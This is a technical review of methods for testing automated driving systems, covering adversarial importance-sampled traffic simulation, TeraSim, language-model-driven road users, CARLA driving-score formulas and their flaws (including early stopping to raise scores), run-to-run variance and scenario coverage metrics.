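Feng, Liu and their co-authors, most of them at the University of Michigan, have developed this approach since 2021. They begin with a naturalistic driving environment, which is simulated traffic where each manoeuvre is as frequent as it is in real driving. For the 2021 version, they used recordings from dry motorways in daylight to count how often drivers chose each manoeuvre at a given speed and distance from other cars. Every second, the simulation uses those frequencies to pick one of 33 manoeuvres at random for each car, either a lane change to the left or right or one of 31 levels of acceleration.

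They then turn this into a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment by adding four steps:

1. For every manoeuvre open to each nearby car, the simulator multiplies the natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality.
2. The simulator adds up the criticality for each car and selects the car with the highest total. If no total exceeds a threshold, it leaves the traffic alone.
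3. It usually draws the selected car's manoeuvre in proportion to criticality, but with a set probability ε it uses the natural frequencies instead.
4. It records the ratio of natural to simulated probability for use in the weight.

Because the first step includes the natural probability, the simulator selects only manoeuvres that recorded drivers made. The third step keeps all natural manoeuvres possible and limits each ratio to at most 1/ε.

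The chance of a crash depends on how the ego vehicle reacts, which the tester does not know in advance. Feng and colleagues approximated the system under test with standard formulas for following cars and changing lanes. A poor approximation makes the test less efficient but does not bias the result, because the weights use the probabilities that the simulator applied.

The simulator changed only three or four manoeuvres per kilometre, or 1.5% to 1.7% of those near the ego vehicle. Each test covered 400 metres. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, one driving system needed 500 times fewer tests than in natural traffic, and the other about 6,000 times fewer. A single speed-up figure is not very informative, because in repeated trials with different values of ε the savings ranged from about 240 to 390 times for the first system and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the second.

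The second system crashed about once every 9 kilometres in the adversarial traffic. After weighting, the rate was about one crash per 2.5 million kilometres. The weighted rates for five types of crash also matched those in the natural traffic, within the precision of the test.

The 2021 method does not suit long drives. With ε at 0.5, each harmless choice by a selected car can double the weight. The weight doubles once or twice in 400 metres but could double about 100 times in 25 kilometres.

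### From 400 metres to a whole commute

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability that a nearby car would act dangerously at any moment. The network learned by trial and error, with a reward for making the crash-rate estimate more precise.

Uneventful driving also makes this training difficult, because almost every time step contains nothing useful to learn from. The researchers deleted the uneventful steps and joined the remaining ones together. In an early experiment, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

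Feng and colleagues tested trips of up to 25 kilometres, about the average American's one-way commute. These are their results for a three-lane motorway, with a target precision of 30%.

| Trip length | Trips needed | Total distance | Speed-up over natural traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 44,000 | 17,600 km | 2,300 times |
| 2 km | 17,000 | 34,000 km | 1,500 times |
| 4 km | 4,500 | 18,000 km | 2,100 times |
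| 25 km | 1,800 | 45,000 km | 940 times |

The saving was smallest for the longest trips, as expected when weights multiply over the course of a trip, but it was still large. In the training data, 8% of the 400-metre trips contained a critical moment, compared with 91% of the 25-kilometre trips. Even on the long trips, 99.76% of the time steps were uneventful.

The most thorough check compared 234 million trips in natural traffic with 3.15 million in the adversarial traffic, each covering 400 metres of a two-lane motorway. The raw crash rate was about 20,000 times higher in the adversarial traffic. After weighting, the two sets matched in the types of crash, the speed differences at impact and the pattern of near misses.

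One variant of the training used the network's own latest behaviour to collect new training data. The raw crash rate rose steadily, but the weighted estimate from the resulting traffic was below the true crash rate, probably because the traffic produced some kinds of crash very often and others hardly at all. A high raw crash rate is therefore not evidence that the weighted estimate is right.

The method also worked at a busy German roundabout, where it needed 3,760 tests and was about 2,400 times faster than testing in natural traffic. On two test tracks, a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, reacted to simulated cars. Feng and colleagues reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated a speed-up of about 100,000 times. Checking those two estimates directly would take at least 20 million tests in natural traffic, which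 is too many to drive.

All these checks compare one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues state that "unbiased" means agreement with their naturalistic environment, so any error in that environment carries over to the estimate. For example, they varied roads and vehicle movements but left out weather, so these tests would not reveal that a system crashes mainly in heavy rain.

### TeraSim and city streets

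TeraSim (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an open-source simulator from the same group, extends the approach to city traffic with pedestrians and cyclists. It defines each dangerous behaviour by a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle travelling at least 5 metres per second slower, the simulator may make the driver run into it. It can also add roadworks and lane closures, and the traffic adapts to them.

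Sun and colleagues ran Autoware through about 6,000 simulated drives and estimated one crash every 387 kilometres. The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users and the colours of the traffic lights, so none of the crashes were caused by perception errors.

One crash shows how events can combine on a continuous drive. A car cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a complete stop. The other car drove away, but Autoware started moving again so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. When Liu and colleagues later gave Autoware 36 scripted cut-ins, it avoided a collision in all of them but overreacted in 81% of runs. A tester who looked only for collisions would miss the overreaction that had contributed to the earlier crash. Such a crash helps testers find faults but may barely affect the estimated crash rate. If the simulation made the cut-in and the inattentive driver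 behind each 1,000 times too common, the crash's weight in that estimate would be about one in a million.

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used TeraSim with a model of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. They estimated that Autoware crashed once every 535 kilometres, about 1,000 times the human rate. The drives also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

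To validate the simulated human traffic, Liu and colleagues compared its crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, with Michigan's 3.00. The mix of crashes by type and road layout was also close to that of Ann Arbor, where Mcity is located. However, TeraSim's users can adjust the probabilities of dangerous behaviour until the crashes match real statistics, so the agreement may show only that the adjustment worked. Liu and colleagues had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

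Crash statistics are also a poor guide to how often road users do things that people handle easily but an automated system does not. If human drivers almost never crash when a cyclist wobbles, crash records will contain little evidence of how often cyclists wobble. This gap could matter a good deal, because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Measuring how often ordinary behaviour occurs requires recordings of ordinary driving.

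*TeraSim-World* (2025) describes a version of TeraSim that generates dangerous events, with matching camera video, at any location in the world. A simulated driver who runs a red light in Rome can reveal a fault in the automated driving system, but estimating the system's crash rate there would require data on how often drivers in Rome run red lights.

### Road users that follow written instructions

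Some rare events are hard to express as a change in speed or lane. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a simulator in which a language model controls selected road users according to written roles. In one situation, pedestrians dash across the road to catch an approaching bus. In another, bicycles lying across the pavement force people to walk towards the traffic.

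Every two seconds, the model receives the role, a description and picture of the surroundings, and the result of its last action. For a pedestrian, it outputs a direction and speed, and sometimes an action such as picking up a box or getting into a car. For a vehicle, it chooses only a general manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, and conventional software works out the path or rejects the command as impossible. When the model planned the vehicles' paths itself, their collision-avoidance score fell from 0.905 to 0.285.

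Gu and colleagues designed over 50 types of situation by hand, each with one to eight such road users, and placed them in more than 230 recorded street scenes. They tested eight planners (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path) in the situations most likely to lead to a collision. Safety scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.774 out of 1. The best planner, PDM Hybrid, combines hand-written rules with learning.

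In ten types of situation that a program could check, the road users did what their roles required 89% of the time with the largest language model and 65% with the smallest. A planner may therefore pass because the event never happened, so the tester should check the log before counting a success. The simulated pedestrians also moved about twice as fast as those in the recordings (2.04 metres per second against 0.97), perhaps because many of the roles involve hurrying.

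Computing speed is another limitation. On a machine with eight graphics cards, testing one simple planner three times took 15.1 hours with the language model running live. For the collision tests, Gu and colleagues saved time by generating the movements beforehand and replaying them for every planner, which took 1.5 hours. But a replayed pedestrian cannot step back when the ego vehicle fails to slow down, and recorded traffic has the same weakness. The live version avoids this problem and would suit a long drive better if the tester could accept the longer running time.

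Importance sampling cannot turn these results into a crash rate, because nobody knows how often the written situations happen in real traffic. The language model's action probabilities reflect its training and the wording of the role, not how often real pedestrians run for buses.

### Seeded events without natural frequencies

If the ego vehicle crashes in a scripted event that a competent driver could handle, it has a fault, however rare the event is. But as with the opening car doors, testers can't calculate a real-world crash rate from these crashes without knowing the event's exposure.

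Knowing how often an event occurs is not enough to estimate a failure rate if the event varies in difficulty, as cut-ins do. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded possible tests by how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake. They left out the trivial and impossible tests and included more of the hardest ones. This is a good way to find faults, but to estimate the failure rate, the tester would have to weight the results at each level of difficulty by that level's share of real cut-ins, as with the stop-sign junctions.

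Real crash records can make staged events more believable. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes a model that learns dangerous behaviour from such records. When the model was set to produce a frontal impact at a junction, 19.3% of runs ended in a collision, against 5.6% for a comparison method. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to choose which vehicle should cause the crash, and uses similar real crashes to guide that vehicle's movements. The resulting crashes are closer to the real mix of crash types. However, calculating a crash rate also requires the number of dangerous events per kilometre, which the mix does not provide.

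A rough upper limit on how often a rare event occurs can be useful. Suppose recordings show that pedestrians run out in front of cars less than once per 50,000 kilometres, and the system hits 10% of them in a representative set of tests. This event then adds at most 2 crashes per million kilometres. The tester needs a more exact frequency only if that crash rate is too high to accept.

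## Scoring a long drive

The log of a long drive may list dozens of infractions, but most published comparisons reduce it to one number, usually CARLA's driving score. On long routes, this score depends so much on distance and the version of the formula that the same driving can earn 2 or 18 points out of 100.

### The driving score

The benchmark software calculates three figures for each route. Route completion, *R*, is the percentage of the route that the ego vehicle covered. The infraction penalty, *P*, starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as infractions build up. (Many papers call it the infraction score.) The driving score is the product of the two:

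driving score = *R* × *P*

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the original penalty as the product of one factor per infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Distance driven off the road does not count toward the score. A car also loses points for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic.

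The overall score is the mean of the route scores, not mean completion multiplied by mean penalty. Suppose a car finishes one route with a penalty of 0.2 and covers 20% of another without an infraction. It scores 20 on each route, so its overall score is 20. Multiplying mean completion (60%) by mean penalty (0.6) would give 36.

Systems that drive very differently can get similar scores. On Longest6 v2, the converted version of Longest6, *BLUE* reports 36 points for its own system and 34 for a rival, CriticVLA. BLUE completed 84% of the distance with a mean penalty multiplier of 0.43, while CriticVLA completed 66% with 0.55. BLUE got further but committed more infractions. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) examines both components to find out whether a low score comes mainly from lack of progress or from infractions.

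### Why long routes score so low

Jia and colleagues designed Bench2Drive partly because this penalty can make scores vary widely between runs that differ by only one or two mistakes. In their hypothetical example, three runs each complete 90% of a route, with zero, one and two red-light violations. The scores are 90, 63 and 44.1, with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

The problem reverses when a car commits many infractions, because each additional one barely lowers the score. A car that finishes a route with 10 red-light violations scores 2.8, and one with 11 scores 2.0. A system that halves its violations from 20 to 10 gains less than three points. When Jia and colleagues wrote in 2024, every entry on Leaderboard 2.0 scored below 10.

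A simple model shows how much of this comes from length alone. Suppose a car runs red lights at random, on average λ times per kilometre, and each violation multiplies the penalty by *p*. The number of violations in *d* kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for random events at a steady rate, and the average penalty is

e^(−λ(1 − *p*)*d*)

With one violation per kilometre and *p* = 0.7, the expected penalty multiplier is e^(−0.3*d*) for a route of *d* kilometres. If no drive ends early, the same violation rate gives an expected score of 95.6 on a 150-metre Bench2Drive route, 54.9 on a 2-kilometre route and 2.4 on an official validation route of average length, 12.39 kilometres.

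### Stopping early to score more

The same model shows how to cheat. If the car parks after *d* kilometres of a route of length *L*, its expected score is

100 × (*d*/*L*) × e^(−λ(1 − *p*)*d*)

Completion rises in proportion to distance while the penalty multiplier shrinks exponentially, so their product peaks and then falls. The peak is at *d* = 1/(λ(1 − *p*)), which is 3.33 kilometres here. A car that stops there on the 12.39-kilometre route completes 27% of it and scores 9.9, four times what it would have scored if it had finished the route.

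Zimmerlin and colleagues published this argument in 2024 and used it in the CARLA challenge. Their version treats infractions as evenly spaced, which gives slightly shorter distances. They estimated that their system, TransFuser++, would score best by stopping after 1.18 kilometres, and they set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. On the validation routes, stopping early instead of driving as far as possible raised one version's score from 0.96 to 5.10, while its average completion fell from 69% to 11%.

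They also noticed that no good entry on the official test server had completed more than 18.1% of the distance, and concluded that all of them were stopping early, deliberately or not. An entry can do this without being programmed to. If developers choose between versions by driving score alone, they will tend to pick ones that get stuck at a point that helps the score.

### The formula since 2025

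In announcing Leaderboard 2.1, CARLA explained that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish the route. The announcement says that the penalty changed from exponential to linear. The official CARLA formula is not linear, however:

*P* = 1/(1 + *c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + …)

Here *n*₁ is the number of infractions of the first type, *c*₁ is the coefficient for that type, and so on for the other types. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos et al., 2026) gives the same formula. Only the sum in the denominator is linear. A linear penalty of 1 − 0.4*n* would reach zero by the third red light.

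| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty after one in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a blocking event | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
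| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first infraction costs almost the same as before. The formulas differ when infractions pile up: ten red-light violations leave 2.8% of the score under the old formula and 20% under the new one. These are the expected scores for the same imaginary driver, with one random red-light violation per kilometre:

| Drive | Leaderboard 2.0 | Leaderboard 2.1 |
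|---|---|---|
| 150 m, completed | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| 2 km, completed | 54.9 | 61.2 |
| 12.39 km, completed | 2.4 | 17.8 |
| 12.39 km, parked after 3.33 km | 9.9 | 12.8 |

The new formula meets CARLA's goal of making driving on score higher than parking, but only if infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route. A car that has covered 11.39 of 12.39 kilometres without an infraction has 91.9 points. If it drives the last kilometre and hits a pedestrian, it finishes with 50. A system that could recognise a difficult final stretch would still score higher by parking before it.

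The length of a drive also still affects its score a great deal, and most of the objection from Jia and colleagues still applies. Their three runs would now score 90, 64.3 and 50, with a standard deviation of about 17 instead of 19.

CARLA advises against comparing results from the two versions, and the results for TransFuser++ show why. Zimmerlin and colleagues measured a score of 1.08 on the validation routes under the old formula, with the town left out of the training data. Koran and colleagues measured 4.44 under the new formula, even though the system completed less of the distance in their runs (39% against 50%).

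The formula is a better test of custom scoring code than the sample output on CARLA's page. The sample shows a penalty of 0.8 for a drive with one red-light violation, which matches neither version.

### Scores that allow for distance

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the normalized driving score. It replaces the penalty for the whole drive with a penalty per kilometre:

normalized driving score = *R* × *p*₁^(*n*₁/*d*) × *p*₂^(*n*₂/*d*) × …

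A car that runs one red light per kilometre has a per-kilometre penalty of 0.7 however far it drives. It scores 70 if it finishes the route and 19 if it parks after 3.33 of 12.39 kilometres. Zimmerlin and colleagues then multiplied all the factors by 0.2 to keep the results in a familiar range, so the red-light factor becomes 0.14 and the car that finishes scores 14. Papers that report this score need to state which factors they used.

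Infractions per kilometre are easier to interpret, and the benchmark software already reports them. Each type of infraction needs its own rate, because a combined rate doesn't show how many infractions were missed stop signs and how many were pedestrian collisions. Each rate also needs a confidence interval. If a car has four collisions in 50 kilometres, the rate is 0.08 per kilometre, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.20. With 100 collisions in 1,250 kilometres, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 0.065–0.097.

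These intervals assume that collisions are independent. If collisions cluster within drives, the bootstrap is a better method. The tester draws whole drives from the results, which keeps each cluster together. The draws are random, with repeats allowed, and continue until the new set has as many drives as the original. The tester then calculates the new set's collision rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval.

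A collision rate can also help show whether a higher driving score reflects fewer collisions per kilometre. Koran and colleagues added a collision-warning module to TransFuser++ and raised its driving score by 14%, from 4.44 to 5.07, but its collision rate fell only from 1.647 to 1.609 per kilometre. Over three runs, these rates correspond to roughly 480 collisions in 294 kilometres without the module and 500 in 313 with it. The intervals for both rates run from about 1.5 to 1.8, so the data are not good evidence that the module reduced collisions per kilometre.

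### The same systems on short and long routes

Several recent systems have scores on both short and long benchmarks. The table uses figures from Nguyen and colleagues, *BLUE* and *PlanT 2.0*. TFv5 is another name for TransFuser++, and TFv6 is its successor, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on data from their LEAD expert. PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, receive the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. The Town13 column gives normalized scores on the official validation routes for versions that were not trained in that town.

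| System | Bench2Drive score | Longest6 v2 score | Longest6 v2 completion | Town13 normalized score | Equivalent short routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 7 | 56% | – | 19 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 22 | 70% | – | 9 |
| TFv5 | 83.5 | 23 | 70% | 2.1 | 8 |
| CriticVLA | 88.0 | 34 | 66% | – | 8 |
| BLUE | 90.6 | 36 | 84% | – | 10 |
| TFv6 | 95.2 | 62 | 91% | 4.0 | 10 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 74.7 | 99% | 13.4 | 4 |
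| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 73 | 100% | 58.5 | 10 |

The last column is a rough way to separate the effect of the formula from real weakness on long drives. It shows how many Bench2Drive routes in a row would produce the Longest6 score if the losses simply multiplied:

equivalent short routes = ln(long score/100) ÷ ln(short score/100)

A Longest6 route is about 10 to 13 times as long as a Bench2Drive route. SimLingo scores 85 on Bench2Drive and 22 on Longest6, which is about what a system would score if it lost 15% of its remaining score on each of nine short routes in a row. The same calculation gives 8 to 10 short routes for six of the eight systems, so length alone could account for their whole fall in score.

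HiP-AD is the clear exception. Its value of 19 and completion of 56% suggest a real difficulty with longer drives. Nguyen and colleagues mention that its training data was optimised for Bench2Drive. PlanT 2.0 is an exception in the other direction, probably because many of its Bench2Drive failures involved driving around obstacles such as roadworks, which are absent from Longest6's older events.

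This comparison is limited because Longest6 has easier events than Bench2Drive, and fewer per kilometre, so a value of 10 could still hide some weakness on long drives. The two benchmarks may also treat slow driving differently.

Success rates fall with route length in the same way. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier systems had a success rate of 0% on Longest6 v2. A system that drives 67% of short routes without an infraction would get through ten in a row only about 2% of the time, so one would expect fewer than one flawless drive in 36. *CLEAR* improved its own systems on both benchmarks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

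On Town13, completion is more informative than the driving score. TFv6 completes 91% of the distance on Longest6 but 40% on the Town13 validation routes. With Town13 in its training data, it completes 72%, so much of the shortfall seems to come from unfamiliar streets. PDM-Lite, which is given the location of everything, completes 83%, so most of the distance is drivable with that information.

Papers can also leave strong competing systems out of their comparisons. *BLUE* presents its 36 points on Longest6 v2 as a new best result, but its comparison omits TFv6, which had already scored 43 with cameras alone.

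### One mistake, several infractions

Koran and colleagues found that collisions were by far the most common infractions for TransFuser++ and led to many of the others. A crash can lower the score both through the penalty and, because it often leaves the car stuck, by reducing how much of the route the car completes.

Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a case in which the car turned through dense traffic, hit another vehicle and stopped. A pedestrian then walked into it. Under the 2.1 formula, the vehicle collision alone gives a penalty factor of 1/1.7 = 0.59. The pedestrian collision lowers it to 1/2.7 = 0.37, and a timeout afterwards would lower it to 1/3.1 = 0.32, with all three infractions resulting from one badly judged turn.

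The remedy is to count incidents as well as infractions. A tester could treat everything after an infraction as part of the same incident until the car has driven, say, 100 metres in its lane without another infraction. Choosing this distance before looking at the results matters more than its exact value.

A simulated car can also keep driving after a crash that would end a real trip. The kilometres after the crash are useful for finding more faults, but they do not represent a normal journey. Recording the distance to the first collision gives a figure that does not depend on them.

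The driving score does not account for fault, even though background vehicles caused about a quarter of the accidents in the four-system comparison by Li and colleagues. *Lao Siji* (2026) handles this better. For its tests on 433 reconstructed street scenes, it reports how many scenes scored zero and how many of those zeros came from the car leaving the road or causing a collision. This distinction matters because the other road users in these scenes only replay recorded movements.

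Any rule for assigning fault will sometimes be wrong. Under a simple rule, a car that is hit from behind is not at fault, but Autoware's needless stop after another vehicle cut in front of it led to such a crash. It is safer to publish the counts of all collisions and of at-fault collisions, along with the rule used to assign fault.

### How much scores vary between runs

Klingner, Müller and colleagues ran CARLA's rule-based expert three times on the same ten long routes (*On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*). It scored 46.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The expert isn't trained, so the whole spread came from the simulation. With so few routes, one blocked car can move the average by several points.

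For learned systems, training adds a second source of variation, because training the same network from different random starting values produces systems that drive differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained TFv5 three times and tested each version once. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.3 points on Bench2Drive and 4.4 on Longest6 v2. With a standard deviation of 4.4, two systems can be reliably distinguished with three runs each only if their averages differ by about ten points, far more than the two-point gap between BLUE and CriticVLA.

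Small gaps on the official leaderboard deserve the same caution. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical entries differ by more than one point, while the top two systems in their comparison scored 6.9 and 5.6. They credit their method of filtering training data with raising the score from 5.2 to 5.6, a gain well within that variation.

If *T* is the number of trained versions and *E* the number of test runs for each, the standard error of the average score is roughly

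√(σ²_train/*T* + σ²_run/(*T* × *E*))

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points both between trained versions and between repeated runs of one version, and the budget allows nine runs. Testing one version nine times gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Testing three versions three times each, as in *PlanT 2.0*, gives 2.0, and testing nine versions once each gives 1.4. Testing several versions matters for claims about a training method. A company checking whether one release is good enough needs to repeat only the test runs, because it will ship only that version.

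Comparing two systems route by route on the same routes removes the variation caused by some routes being harder. Koran and colleagues averaged three runs on each of the 20 validation routes and compared the two versions in pairs. Their module's gain of 0.63 points was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016 in a one-sided test), although it would be easy to dismiss as noise without the pairing.

Repeating a long drive takes a lot of computing time. *BLUE* reports that one pass through the 36 Longest6 routes takes 56 hours on a high-end graphics card for its own system and 193 hours for CriticVLA. This probably explains why so many papers report few runs, but it doesn't make the result of a single run more reliable.

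### When the test software changes the score

Bench2Drive has two scoring protocols. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), one multiplies penalties for slow driving into the driving score, while the other reports them separately and allows more time. The Hydra-NeXt system scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

The software between the driving system and the simulated car can matter even more. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examines the default controller in Bench2Drive, which turns a system's planned path into steering. Under certain conditions, the controller steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the planned path. In some situations it did this in more than half of all time steps.

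With this behaviour switched off in a retest on ten routes, UniAD fell from 53.4 points to 19.8, while VAD, a similar system, stayed at about 52. A dummy driver that used no sensors, travelled at 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6. Ten routes are few, but UniAD's fall is too large to ignore. Such a controller would make scores especially misleading on a long drive, because it corrects the small steering errors that would otherwise build up.

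Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The software cuts each drive into one-second pieces and counts the comfortable ones, so every second a car is stuck counts as comfortable. Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. It fell to 0.06 when they corrected the calculation and scored comfort per metre driven. Any measure that averages over time has this weakness on long drives, where a car may be stuck for minutes.

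Rerunning a published system before testing a new one is a good precaution. *Lao Siji* did this and found that its scores differed from the published ones by an average of 0.014 per scene, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.037, so its setup showed no clear bias.

### The part of the route that nobody tested

A drive ends early when the car gets stuck or strays too far from its route, when time runs out, or when the software fails. The rest of the route then produces no data, which is easy to overlook in a table of infractions per kilometre.

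In the tests by Koran and colleagues, TransFuser++ drove an average of 98 of the 248 kilometres of validation routes per run, leaving about 150 kilometres untested. Its rate of 1.647 collisions per kilometre mainly reflects the early parts of the routes. If a difficult roundabout comes at kilometre nine and most drives end by kilometre five, the log will contain hardly any failures there.

This can also make a better system look worse. Koran and colleagues trained another version of TransFuser++ from scratch with their warning module. It drove furthest (111.5 kilometres) and had the fewest collisions per kilometre (1.583), but its driving score was 4.88, below the 5.07 of the version they had only fine-tuned. They attribute the lower score to more infractions of other kinds. A system that gets further may also meet harder events that other systems never reached. Comparing two systems only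 on the stretches both completed removes this unfairness, although the ego vehicles may still enter those stretches in different states.

To test the stretches the car never reached, the tester can start a new drive beyond the point where it got stuck, or plan several starting points along every route before testing begins. These extra drives should not count toward the original driving score, and they cannot show how the car would have behaved if it had driven there itself. A plot of how many drives were still running at each kilometre shows which parts of the routes have enough data.

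Testers also need a fixed rule for software failures. Jia and colleagues give a score of zero to routes on which a system's behaviour crashes the simulator, whereas CARLA's leaderboard can rerun the route. Dropping these routes makes the score too high if the simulator crashes more often on difficult ones.

### A minimum report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret the score of a long drive:

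- **Test version:** the benchmark release, the penalty formula and its factors, the treatment of slow driving, and the controller.
- **Routes:** their number and lengths, the scripted events on them, and whether the system trained in the same town.
- **Score:** route completion, infraction penalty and driving score for every route, as well as the averages.
- **Rates:** the number of infractions of each type, the kilometres driven, and a confidence interval that allows for clusters within drives.
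- **Incidents:** the number of separate incidents, the rule for grouping infractions, and the distance to the first collision.
- **Fault:** all collisions and at-fault collisions, with the rule for telling them apart.
- **Repeats:** the number of trained versions, the number of runs for each, and the spread between them.
- **Endings:** where and why each drive ended, including deliberate stops and software failures, and how many planned kilometres the car never drove.
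- **Reference drivers:** the scores of a rule-based expert and a very simple driver on the same routes with the same software.

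## Measuring which situations the drives covered

The score of a long drive is hard to interpret without a record of what the ego vehicle encountered. Coverage is the share of situation classes on a stated list that occurred in the tests. Testers can calculate it from the same logs they use to count infractions, but the result depends heavily on how they define the classes.

### From a drive log to a coverage figure

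Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, measured the coverage of simulated CARLA drives in four steps:

1. They cut each log wherever the ego vehicle entered or left a junction, so every piece contains one junction or one stretch of road between junctions. The average piece lasts 35 seconds.
2. A program checks each piece for features such as rain, a stop sign, a left turn or oncoming traffic.
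3. The combination of features determines the situation class.
4. The program divides the number of classes that occurred by the number that the list allows.

Suppose the list records only whether the ego vehicle turns left or goes straight, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian crosses. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. One left turn with an oncoming car and a crossing pedestrian covers one class, so coverage is 12.5%.

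Schallau and colleagues arrange the features in a tree because some features depend on others. In their scheme, for example, a car can change lanes only on a road with several lanes, so they put lane changes on the multi-lane branch. The tree keeps many impossible combinations out of the total.

The thresholds in step 2 can change which situations count as covered. In a longer version of the paper, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) count a pedestrian as crossing only if the pedestrian is in the ego vehicle's lane and at most 10 metres ahead. An ego vehicle that stops 12 metres short of a pedestrian is therefore not recorded as having met one, but a vehicle that brakes late and comes within 10 metres is. A threshold based on stopping distance would avoid this.

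### Finer classes, lower coverage

Schallau and colleagues recorded 100 five-minute simulated runs, each with a random map, time of day and weather, and up to 200 vehicles. They analysed every run once from each vehicle's viewpoint, which gave 113,767 situations and 1,104 hours of driving. They classified these situations with six different lists.

| What the classes describe | Possible classes | Classes met | Coverage |
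|---|---|---|---|
| Road type, manoeuvre, signs and lights | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Weather, time of day, traffic density | 42 | 41 | 98% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different conditions | 84 | 76 | 90% |
| Other road users and traffic density | 96 | 70 | 73% |
| Road, manoeuvre, other road users and density | 360 | 175 | 49% |
| All features together | 5,040 | 1,338 | 27% |

Coverage fell from 100% to 27% although the drives were the same. Some classes occurred far more often than others. On the list of 360, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of all situations, and the other 160 that occurred made up the rest.

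Five pairs of features never occurred together: overtaking with a lane change or a red light, stop signs with heavy traffic, and yield signs with medium or heavy traffic. The structure of the tree implies that 1,344 of the 5,040 classes contain at least one of these pairs. Deleting those classes would raise coverage from 27% to 36% without any more driving, so a tester needs a reason for each deletion. Yield signs in heavy traffic are common in real cities. The drives missed this combination because the three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. The combination should stay on the list, and covering it requires a better map.

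Coverage may never level off if the classes are very fine. Schallau and colleagues contrast their results with those of Hartjen and colleagues, who found no significant sign that the number of distinct manoeuvre sequences levelled off as the data grew. Twenty independent yes-or-no features give more than a million classes. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that testing every combination is infeasible and that everyone involved has to accept the coverage criterion. They should accept it before the drives begin, since anyone can raise the coverage figure afterwards by merging classes.

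### Lists, graphs and reachable space

A hand-made list is the easiest to read and to compare with traffic records. CARLA's 21 numbered event types could serve as one. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) applies ten such categories to more than 200,000 situations from motorway recordings and finds that coverage can reach 100% under certain conditions. The paper leaves the question of whether the recordings themselves are complete for later work.

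Combinations of conditions, like those in the tree, can reveal gaps that nobody thought to list. But a feature such as "oncoming traffic" does not record how many other cars there are or where they are.

Graphs keep more of this information. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns any moment of a CARLA drive into a scene graph. Each road user, lane or sign is a point, and lines between the points record relations such as "in the same lane", "near" or "to the left of". The tool can simplify the graph, for example by replacing dozens of points along the road surface with one point per lane. S3C, an earlier coverage method from the same group, treats moments with the same simplified graph as one class. The tester controls how fine the classes are by choosing the distance thresholds and the level of road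 detail.

Exact matching is strict, because one extra parked car makes a new graph. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* offers two alternatives. One searches each graph for small hand-made patterns, such as one car following another, and calculates how much of the graph the patterns account for. The other trains a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so a tester can look for clusters and outliers. The clusters aren't labeled, though, so somebody has to look at the scenes in them to find out what the drives did or did not cover.

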